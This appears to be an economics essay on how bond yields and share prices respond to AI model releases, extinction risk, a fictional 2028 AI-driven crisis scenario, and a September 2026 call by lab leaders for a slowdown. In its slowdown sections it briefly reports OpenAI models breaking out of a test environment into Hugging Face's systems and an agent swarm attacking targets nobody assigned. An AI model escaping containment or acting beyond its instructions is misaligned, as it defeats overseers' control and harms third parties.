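With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ of 1, no chance of extinction and no uncertainty, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30% a year, Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI that goes well, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but extinction becomes 1% likely every year, the rate rises to 4%. At 3%, a promise of $100 in 20 years costs about $55 today. At 4% it costs about $46, which is roughly 18% less, about the same as the chance of extinction within those 20 years.

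In the equation, explosive growth and extinction both raise the real interest rate, so a high rate doesn't show which one investors expect. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published a blog post with a model in which transformative AI had a 2% to 4% chance of arriving each year. The model predicted a 30-year real rate of 5.8% if the AI was certain to be safe and 6.3% if it was certain to kill everyone.

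The argument also applies only to extinction. After a disaster that most people survive, bonds may still pay, and the survivors will badly need the money. Chow and colleagues accept that fear of such disasters probably lowers real rates, because people save more as a precaution. Many AI warnings concern mass harm or loss of control, which people might survive, so investors who took these warnings seriously might push yields down.

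### Are markets ignoring transformative AI?

When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%. Their model predicted 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with a 15% chance that it would be unsafe if it arrived. It predicted a rate 13 percentage points higher than without AI if there was a 50% chance of arrival within five years. No real rate in their data had exceeded 5%. They concluded that markets either did not expect transformative AI soon or were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make a lot of money by betting against government bonds.

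One commenter on the post objected that traders had never considered the probability of transformative AI, so prices could not reflect it. Others replied that professional investors have strong incentives not to ignore an important probability, because they would miss profits. But another commenter, familiar with the trading firm Jane Street, pointed out that it doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. The commenters also argued about whether markets had reacted weeks late to Covid-19 in early 2020. DeepSeek's R1 took a week to affect Nvidia's share price, which is another reason to doubt that markets always absorb news about AI quickly.

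In survey data from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, although several other studies have found a weak or negative relationship. There is much less evidence that extinction risk affects interest rates. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more, which fits the idea that people save less if they expect to die sooner. But nobody has measured how interest rates respond to changes in extinction risk.

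The theory also has exceptions. If people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that the effect also depends on what growth consists of. If AI keeps producing new goods that people want, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become. Neither exception affects the prediction for extinction.

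### Yields around thirty releases

The level of interest rates depends on central banks, government debt, ageing populations and much else. Andrews and Farboodi therefore studied how yields changed around model releases. The latest version of their study, from July 2026, covers 30 dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It includes major releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four labs most often near the top of a leaderboard based on people's blind comparisons of models' answers.

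Bond yields fell between 30 trading days before a release and 30 trading days after it, by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards.

Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. A day might be ten days after one release and five days before another. Andrews and Farboodi assumed that the releases' effects add up, and used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among all the releases whose windows include it.

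Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to check whether chance could explain the falls. The permutation test, which compares the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates, assumes that the timing of releases within a year is effectively random. That would be wrong if labs hurry to answer one another's releases. The time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole history of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, to see how often the shifted yields show changes as large as the real ones. But it assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period, and it needs so much later data that they had to drop the releases after early July 2025.

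They studied bonds of many maturities, so some results would look significant by chance. To correct for this, they compared the largest change at any maturity with the largest change in each random or shifted sample. The table gives the corrected p-values, which are the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect and the test's other assumptions held.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days either side | Time-shift, 15 days either side | Time-shift, 30 days either side |
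|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all the releases together, only one of the four results is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller of the two windows' p-values gives an overall p-value for both. This is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, so the evidence that yields fall around releases in general is suggestive but not strong.

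### Faster and slower progress

The results are stronger when Andrews and Farboodi take account of what each release revealed, which they measure using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases, which they labelled "faster", and further away around the other 13, which they labelled "slower". Yields fell clearly around the faster releases, while the changes around the slower ones were small and well within the range of chance.

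That contrast alone doesn't prove the groups differ. A more direct test is whether yields fell further when the forecast date moved closer by a larger amount. Over the shorter window, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS (1 would be a perfect match in ordering), and the corrected p-value across all maturities was 0.003. Over the longer window, the p-value was 0.441, so the relationship is either short-lived or hard to detect amid six weeks of other news on each side.

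Yields did not rise around the slower releases, although bad news about AI progress should raise yields if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't bad news. On a separate Metaculus question about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around slower releases and 1.3 points around faster ones. This explanation is plausible, but those averages depend almost entirely on releases in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were nearly certain of the answer after that.

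The falls in yields around faster releases also remain when Andrews and Farboodi drop any one release, including GPT-4's in March 2023, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping two or three can make the result insignificant, but yields still fall. At long maturities, the falls remain significant when they control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news, and when they compare the release dates with those of Federal Reserve meetings or technology conferences.

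By contrast, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around releases than around random dates. Nvidia's shares are so volatile that an effect of several percent over 60 trading days could easily go unnoticed, so this result doesn't contradict the studies that found reactions in other groups of shares over a few days.

### How the study changed

The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) described investors' beliefs as more pessimistic than the latest version does. It concluded that recent releases might have made investors gloomier about AI's effect on growth. A September 2025 version used medians instead of averages and added the first Metaculus data, but its main finding was similar. The table compares the first version with the latest.

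| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek | The same without DeepSeek |
| Period | 2023 and 2024 | November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Release dates in the main analysis | 15 | 30 |
| Trading days either side | 15 | 15 and 30 |
| Method | Simple averages | Regression that allows for overlapping windows |
| Average fall in yields | Nearly 12 basis points | More than 10 basis points at some maturities |
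| Implied fall in the annual chance of an extreme outcome, per release | 0.21 points | 0.098 points |

Doubling the number of dates improved the study. Yields still fell in the larger sample, but the implied change in beliefs was about half as large. The latest version is also more cautious about interpretation and describes several theories in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth.

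DeepSeek's removal matters more than it might seem, because anyone can download its models. The four remaining labs keep their flagship models closed.

### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) studies 47 AI model releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open-weight. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The paper measures bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. The table shows the range of changes in 30-year bond yields across specifications.

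| | Treasury bonds | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Closed releases | −13 to −18 basis points | −7 to −10 basis points |
| Open-weight releases | +11 to +15 basis points | +7 to +9 basis points |
| Difference | 27 to 30 basis points | 15 to 18 basis points |

For Treasury bonds, the difference has a p-value below 0.01. The fall after closed releases is nearly as clear, with p-values of 0.01 or less, but the evidence for the rise after open-weight releases is weaker, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.08. These p-values may all be slightly too small, because in a test with random dates, Björkegren's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 91% or 92% of the time.

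When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the effect is close to zero. The releases in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study would together have lowered long-term yields by about 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. It is hard to believe that AI moved the world's most important bond market that much without anyone noticing. Björkegren's result helps to resolve this puzzle, because if open-weight releases pushed yields back up, the total effect was much smaller.

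Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese labs. Björkegren tested whether capability, distance from the frontier or country of origin could explain the contrast between open-weight and closed releases, and none did so consistently. Whether Metaculus forecasts moved closer or further away made no meaningful difference either. This appears to conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's split, but Björkegren's sample includes open-weight releases. When Björkegren separated open-weight from closed releases, closed releases that brought the forecast closer seemed to lower yields more, though the estimates were extremely imprecise.

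Andrews and Farboodi responded by adding 14 release dates from DeepSeek and Meta, whose main models were open-weight. Yields still fell around the faster releases in this sample of 44 dates, but the declines were less statistically significant.

### Lower growth or less extinction?

In the simple model, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth, see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or are more uncertain. The extreme outcomes are extinction and such abundance that money no longer matters, and a bond would be useless in either case.

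Andrews and Farboodi separate the effect of uncertainty from other explanations by comparing interest rates for different future years. Uncertainty about a growth rate compounds, so it should lower rates more for distant years than for nearer ones. They found that real rates for years more than a decade ahead all fell by similar amounts, about 0.098 points per release, so uncertainty about growth seems to matter little.

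If a lower probability of extreme outcomes explains the entire fall in yields, the equation implies that their annual probability fell by 0.098 percentage points per release. If lower expected growth explains all of it and γ is 2, expected annual growth fell by half as much, or 0.049 percentage points per release.

These numbers become implausible when multiplied by 30 releases. The annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Unless it rose between releases, it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which implies at least a 45% chance of such an outcome over 20 years. Few bond investors can have believed that in 2022, and it would be odd for them to stop believing it during three years of rapid AI progress. Alternatively, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, reducing a forecast of 2% to about 0.5%.

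There is also direct evidence that extreme outcomes are not the only cause. A change in their probability should have the same effect on the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS of the same maturity. But Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS around releases, and the difference was marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more. The simplest explanation is that investors expected lower long-run inflation.

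Fear of a survivable disaster is harder to rule out. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) discusses how AI progress could raise bond prices along with share prices, because safe payments are worth more if a rare disaster might leave people poor. Falling yields would then be a sign of growing fear about AI.

### Wealth, jobs and public debt

Other explanations drop the assumption that everyone gains or loses from AI together. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. AI makes shareholders richer, but the people whose saving determines bond yields own few shares and may lose income from work, so they expect to be poorer and save more. In a related theory by economist Ricardo Caballero, the gains go to wealthy households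 that save much of any extra wealth, and their savings push interest rates down.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the investment firm PIMCO, offers a similar explanation, suggesting that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI save more and buy safe assets. This is compatible with Andrews and Farboodi's finding about uncertainty, because their test concerns uncertainty about the growth of the whole economy. A worker can be sure that the economy will grow and still worry about being made redundant.

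These theories could explain Björkegren's contrast. If a few companies own the best models, most of the gains may go to their shareholders, but the gains may spread more widely if anyone can use the models. Yields would then fall after closed releases and rise after open-weight ones. Björkegren mentions beliefs about who will gain as one possible explanation. Another is that open-weight models lead many more companies to borrow and invest.

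The explanations that depend on shareholders getting richer have a weakness, however. If releases had made shareholders much richer, share prices should have risen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear rise in the S&P 500 or Nvidia. Maresca's abstract also describes the effect on bond yields as muted, so the model may explain the direction of the change better than its cumulative size.

Yields might also have fallen because AI makes the US government's debt safer. Kung and Paron, writing with Hanno Lustig in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. Using official budget projections, they estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. They measured a fall of 9 basis points over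 fifteen days around 17 releases. By their estimates, each release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 percentage points to explain that fall, which is much more plausible than the changes the simple model requires.

If safer government debt were the main cause of the fall in yields, the cost of insuring against a US government default should have fallen around the faster releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that cost. Corporate bond yields also fell, which safer government debt doesn't obviously explain. One might also expect the gap between corporate and government yields to have widened around faster releases, but it did not. These tests aren't decisive, because good AI news could also make companies safer. Kung and Paron acknowledge that the theory also has a political weakness, since Congress might spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did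 with the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

### What a warning should do to yields

These studies examined product releases, which show investors what AI can do, and none tested catastrophe warnings or AGI claims. In the simple model, a growing fear of extinction raises yields, but yields fell around closed releases, so investors did not behave as if that fear had grown. Yields did rise after open-weight releases, and some AI researchers consider open-weight models especially dangerous, but more borrowing or higher expected growth would also raise yields.

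The equation gives a rough idea of how much yields should react to a warning. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years is equivalent to slightly over 1% a year. If investors had previously seen no risk and then fully accepted that estimate, ten-year real yields should have risen by about one percentage point, which would have been obvious. If they gave the estimate only a 5% weight, yields should have risen by about 5 basis points, roughly the size of an ordinary day's move.

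A warning that also makes a slowdown in AI development more likely would have an even less predictable effect on yields. Investors might expect slower economic growth and, if they thought the slowdown would work, a smaller chance of extinction. Both would lower yields and could cancel out the rise caused by the warning itself.

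## February 2026: an imagined economic crisis and falling software shares

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm published a story about an AI-driven economic crisis in 2028. Unlike most warnings, it described which companies would lose money and how. Shares in many of those companies fell sharply the next day. The story contained no new facts about AI, so if it caused the falls, investors were responding to its argument alone.

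### The scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini, 2026) is an imagined memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction".

The trouble starts when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, become good enough for a company to build its own version of rented software in weeks. Software companies have to cut their prices, and those that charge per user, such as ServiceNow, also lose revenue whenever a customer lays off staff. Shoppers' agents compare every delivery app and insurance policy, and they avoid card fees of 2% to 3% by paying with digital tokens tied to the dollar.

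Office workers then lose their jobs in large numbers. They had high incomes, so Citrini assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential consumer spending by 3% to 4%. In an ordinary recession, companies invest less when sales weaken, but here they buy more AI to replace staff. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI, so its combined spending falls by 14% even though its AI budget quadruples. The lost wages reduce sales at other companies, which also replace staff with AI.

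In the scenario, credit makes the crisis worse. Private funds have lent heavily to software companies, partly with life insurers' money, on the assumption that customers would keep renewing. The loans default in 2027, putting pressure on insurers to raise capital or sell assets. Investors then start to doubt the $13 trillion US mortgage market because borrowers can no longer count on keeping their incomes.

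The scenario is an economic collapse in which people survive and money keeps its value, so investors can price it much more easily than the end of humanity. In it, Nvidia still reports record revenue, and the ten-year Treasury yield falls from 4.3% to 3.2%. One would expect yields to fall if workers who fear for their jobs save more.

### From Sunday afternoon to Monday's close

Citrini published the scenario at 2:22 p.m. in New York, about 19 hours before the stock market opened. Overnight futures fell, but Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, noted with surprise that the S&P 500 opened almost flat on Monday and briefly rose. Then software shares dropped, and the selling spread to financial companies. By 1:10 p.m. the index was down 66 points (*Stock Market Update*, 2026), more than nine-tenths of its loss for the day.

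On February 23, the S&P 500 closed down 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow 1.7%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Companies in Citrini's story fell much further. American Express lost 7.2%, Mastercard 5.8% and Visa 4.5%, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). DoorDash lost 6.6% (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and a fund that tracks software shares fell about 5% (Fintool, 2026).

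These falls were larger than the stocks' usual daily movements. Assuming a beta of 1, Visa's abnormal return was −3.5% and American Express's was −6.2%. If the standard deviations of their daily abnormal returns were 1.5% and 2%, the test statistics would be about −2.3 and −3.1.

Many commentators blamed Citrini for the selling. TheStreet Pro called the report the primary reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

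### Tariffs, COBOL and IBM

CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) reports that President Trump announced a 10% tariff on other countries on Friday, after the Supreme Court ruled against his earlier tariffs, and raised it to 15% on Saturday. The European Union and India suspended trade talks in response. Tension between the United States and Iran was also rising. Either the tariffs or the tension with Iran could explain a 1% fall in the S&P 500, but neither obviously explains why software companies fell five times as much.

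Anthropic's announcements are a stronger reason to doubt that Citrini caused the fall. On Monday the company posted that its Claude Code tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that still runs many banking, insurance and government systems, largely on IBM's computers. IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their largest daily drop since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). Zacks' *Stock Market News for Feb 24, 2026* (2026) attributes a fall in cybersecurity shares to another Anthropic product, which scans code for security flaws.

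The COBOL post was closer to advertising than to a scientific result. Anthropic had promoted Claude Code in a webinar the previous August as a way to update old systems, and IBM had sold its own AI tool for translating COBOL since 2023. Investors may have learned more from the post about how directly Anthropic meant to compete for this work than about what AI could do. IBM's shares were also falling before the post. *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026) reports a 27% loss for February, which means that IBM had lost about 16% before Monday.

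A small event study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines the reaction to Anthropic's COBOL news and does not cite Citrini. It covers eight companies, including IBM, that sell services for old computer systems, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The benchmark is seven software and cloud companies. The event date is 24 February, and the table gives average abnormal returns over two windows.

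| Group | 23 to 25 February | 24 and 25 February only |
|---|---|---|
| Service companies | −6.4% | −0.9% |
| Financial companies | −2.6% | +0.3% |

Almost all of the reaction therefore came on Monday 23 February, when investors were also discussing Citrini's scenario. The financial companies' losses are hard to explain with COBOL alone. Cheaper modernisation should save banks and insurers money, so good news about Claude Code might have raised their share prices. Citrini's scenario, by contrast, threatens card fees and loans, and two of the companies, American Express and Capital One, appear in it. Tariffs could also have hurt lenders.

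Companies whose filings mentioned old systems more often did not fall significantly further either, although a sample of 31 is too small to settle the question. The study probably understates any effect common to software and financial shares, because the benchmark companies were falling too. At least four of the seven lost 4.6% to 8.0% on Monday.

### Did it matter which companies Citrini named?

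If investors simply sold the companies in the story, those companies should have fallen further than similar ones that Citrini left out. The table compares Monday's falls. *Stock Market Update* reported the asset manager figures during the trading day, and the software figures come from Fintool.

| Industry | Named by Citrini | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Business software | ServiceNow −4.6%, Salesforce −5.3% | Intuit −8.0%, Docusign −7.4%, Adobe −4.8% |
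| Private asset managers | Apollo −5.8% | Ares −6.7% |

Being named made no visible difference to a software company's share price. ServiceNow and Salesforce lost an average of 5.0%, about the same as the software fund. The three unnamed software companies lost an average of 6.7%, but they came from Fintool's list of companies that had done especially badly, so their average probably overstates the industry's typical loss. The comparison leaves out cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike, which fell about 10%, because Anthropic's code scanner affected them directly.

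The comparison is weak evidence against people having chosen which shares to sell from a list. It is much weaker evidence about whether Citrini's argument moved prices, because an argument about software companies applies to both Intuit and ServiceNow. Asset managers' shares had also begun falling the week before.

The fall in payment company shares is the best evidence that Citrini's scenario affected prices. The idea that shopping agents would avoid card fees was central to the scenario, and market reports linked the fall to Citrini rather than to a new product. But Citrini named all the large card companies, so there is no good comparison group. Reports of Mastercard's fall range from 3.7% to 6.3%, probably because some used prices from before the close.

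The size of the falls suggests investors worried more about particular industries than about a general collapse. In Citrini's scenario, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and then loses 38%, which would leave it around 28% below its level on the Friday before publication. Even if the scenario caused all of the index's 1% fall on Monday, investors only had to raise the probability of the crisis by about four percentage points. If American Express would lose 60% of its value in the crisis, its 7.2% fall implies an increase of 12 points. A separate threat to card fees would explain the difference.

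### The earlier selloff, after a product release

Software shares had already been falling for weeks when Anthropic released add-ons for Cowork, its AI assistant for office work, on Friday 30 January. One of the add-ons reviews contracts. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16%, and a Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell about 6%.

Software shares fell about as much in early February as on 23 February, but the early February losses could be matched to a particular tool that anyone could try. Investors still did not react until the second trading day after its release, a shorter delay than the one *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes for January 2025.

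Investors then began to fear for companies with no direct link to Cowork. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that might lose out to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that shares in the advertising software company AppLovin fell 19.7%, even though its profit had beaten analysts' forecasts. The S&P 500 would fall less on the day after Citrini's report.

Citrini had commented on this mood on 11 February, writing that for highly valued software companies "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them". The firm advised readers to look instead at makers of physical goods, such as specialised metals and chemicals. It sold investment ideas, not AI models, and its scenario supported an idea it had just published.

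By the close on Monday 23 February, the software fund was down nearly 30% for the year. About 26 percentage points of that loss came before that day, so the scenario cannot explain most of the decline in software. Its more distinctive effect may have been to give nervous investors reasons to sell shares in card companies, delivery apps and private lenders as well.

### Replies and later prices

On Tuesday, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen about 11% in a year, and argued that replacing office workers on such a scale would need so much computing that its price would rise until people were cheaper for many tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, presented the dispute as one about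 basic macroeconomics.

Much of that dispute concerns who would spend the gains from AI. Citrini describes "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. The money companies save on wages still goes to someone, usually shareholders as profit or customers as lower prices. A lasting slump would occur only if those people saved most of the gain, nobody borrowed and spent those savings, and governments did too little to make up the shortfall. The white-collar layoffs Citrini imagines could therefore cause real hardship without causing an economic collapse.

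Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) leaves this question open, including whether AI will make professionals unemployed or more productive and better paid. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* starts from Citrini's premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. According to Jaupi's *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report*, the market newsletter The Kobeissi Letter replied about payments, calling the risks overstated.

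The broad market did not keep falling. The S&P 500 ended February down 0.9% (S&P Global, *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February*, 2026), so its gains and losses on the other days of the month roughly cancelled out. The companies in the event study recovered less. Between 19 and 27 February, the service companies lost 7.6% and the financial companies 4.8% relative to the software benchmark, so Monday's losses had not reversed by the end of the week. In the three days around 5 March, when Anthropic published a study of AI's effects on jobs, the service companies barely moved and the financial companies lost another 3.1%, though a rebound in the benchmark could have caused part of that loss.

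Later prices are even less useful for judging the scenario, because by early April a war had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In August, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) called the software selloff a misguided panic and argued that Salesforce and IBM were thriving with AI.

Citrini returned to the subject in September, after Meta released Muse, a free shopping and errands agent that more than 700,000 people downloaded on its first day. In *Agentic Reality*, Citrini (2026) maintained that the February scenario had made no prediction about the market's direction. It saw recent share moves as a sign that investors were starting to price in some of the disruptions the scenario described. But it no longer expected the losers to include the card companies, whose share moves had been the clearest sign of a reaction to the scenario.

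## September 2026: laboratory leaders call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of rival labs soon agreed. On Monday, chip makers' shares fell sharply while shares in several of their largest customers rose. Share prices had not reacted so clearly to any earlier warning from lab leaders. But Amodei and the others wanted to slow work that uses many chips, so investors may have been reacting to the proposal rather than to the danger.

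### The July letter and a volatile summer

Lab employees had raised the idea of a slowdown in an open letter on Tuesday 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

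Chip shares also fell on 28 July. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down as much as 6% during the day, but the shared date is weak evidence that the letter frightened investors. Roytburg (2026), in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*, gives three other explanations: the Chinese memory maker CXMT had soared on its stock market debut the day before, a Chinese company had reportedly begun mass-producing an important type of chipmaking machine, and investors feared that hyperscalers were overspending. South Korea's main share index had closed nearly 11% lower before dawn in New York, probably before the letter came out, and the US chip index had already fallen on each of the previous three trading days.

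Vlastelica (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* that the chip index lost 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, and closed up or down by at least 4% on nearly half of the month's 22 trading days. Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch. What’s next?* (2026) had linked the swings to high valuations and doubts about how long the boom in AI spending would last. Later news that made a spending cut more likely would therefore reach investors already worried about one.

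### From Saturday's essay to Monday's close

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown that a swarm of AI agents could attack targets nobody had told it to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

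Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and left the details of legislation to a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

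Investors therefore received several kinds of news at once. Faster progress is capability news, which might raise chip makers' share prices. The botnet forecast is a catastrophe warning. The second and third steps make limits on AI development more likely.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded within hours, and contracts tracking AI shares fell in weekend trading, according to 新浪网's *三巨头喊话AI周末合约跳水 vs 服务器历史新高* (2026). In an interview Fortune published on the same Saturday, Altman ruled out an OpenAI share listing in 2026 and said that going public would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety. The New York Times had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

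The idea of a slowdown was also partly known before the essay. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, and Bloomberg reported on Friday that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing its most advanced work. The S&P 500 still rose 0.9% that day. Nvidia had lost about 5% in the four trading days before the essay, and an event window starting on Monday leaves out that fall.

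Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026), published on Sunday, reported that market watchers expected chip makers to fall the most in any selloff on Monday but thought the weakness might not last. The episode is unusually well suited to an event study because reporters had named the event, date, industry and expected direction before the market opened.

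Asian markets reacted first. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2% in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网. It was still down 11.2% when *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (Chan, 2026) reported on the day's trading. The table gives closing moves in New York from three reports: *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (金融界, 2026), *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (郑, 2026) and *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”* (罗, 2026).

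| 14 September 2026 | Business | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chip companies | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.36% |
| AMD | AI chips and processors | −4.4% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.25% |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | −7.25% |
| Coherent | Optical parts for data centres | −12.73% |
| Alphabet | Cloud, AI models, advertising | +3.06% |
| Meta | Social media, AI models | +2.71% |
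| Microsoft | Cloud, software, stake in OpenAI | +1.97% |
| Amazon | Cloud, retail | −1.26% |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday | Business software | +4% to +7.4% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +13.85% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | +13.1% |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −0.48% |
| Nasdaq | Mostly technology companies | −0.56% |

Nvidia lost about $177 billion in market value. Some reports give different figures because they used intraday prices. For example, CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports a 1% fall in the Nasdaq, nearly twice its loss at the close.

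### How unusual was the fall in chip shares?

Assuming a beta of 2, the S&P 500's 0.48% fall implies a 0.96% fall in the chip index, which leaves an abnormal return of −4.9%. The choice of beta hardly matters because the market moved so little. A beta of 1 gives −5.4% and a beta of 3 gives −4.4%.

The residual deviation matters much more.

| Standard deviation of daily abnormal returns | Test statistic |
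|---|---|
| 2% | −2.5 |
| 3% | −1.6 |
| 4% | −1.2 |

Only the first result passes the usual cutoff of 1.96, and a 2% deviation would be low for chip shares in 2026. As a rough estimate from Vlastelica's figures for July, if the index moved by about 5% on the ten most volatile days and about 2% on the other twelve, its standard deviation was about 3.7%. Movements of the wider market would explain part of that, so the residual deviation was perhaps 3% to 3.5%. That would put the test statistic for 14 September between −1.4 and −1.6. July may have been more volatile than the weeks just before the essay, in which case this estimate makes the fall look more ordinary than it was.

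Ranking the days avoids having to estimate a standard deviation. 罗 reports that Monday's drop was the index's largest one-day fall since 1 July. Monday was therefore the worst of the 51 trading days from 2 July onwards, a period that includes most of that volatile July. If the essay had no effect and the 51 days were otherwise alike, a date chosen in advance would have had a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being the worst.

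This is better evidence than the test statistics suggest, because people had chosen the date in advance. It isn't conclusive, since the ranking uses raw rather than abnormal returns, and volatile days tend to cluster. The index also had much worse days later in the year. It fell 12.25% on 5 November, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) reports that it lost 15.7% over eight consecutive losing days in October. A fall of 5.86% was large for September 2026, but one could easily have happened that year without any essay.

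### Oil, interest rates and SoftBank's own news

Investors had other reasons to sell on Monday. Saudi Arabia had shut down a major oil pipeline over the weekend after an attack, and Brent crude rose above $108 a barrel. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that the ten-year Treasury yield touched 5% and that investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

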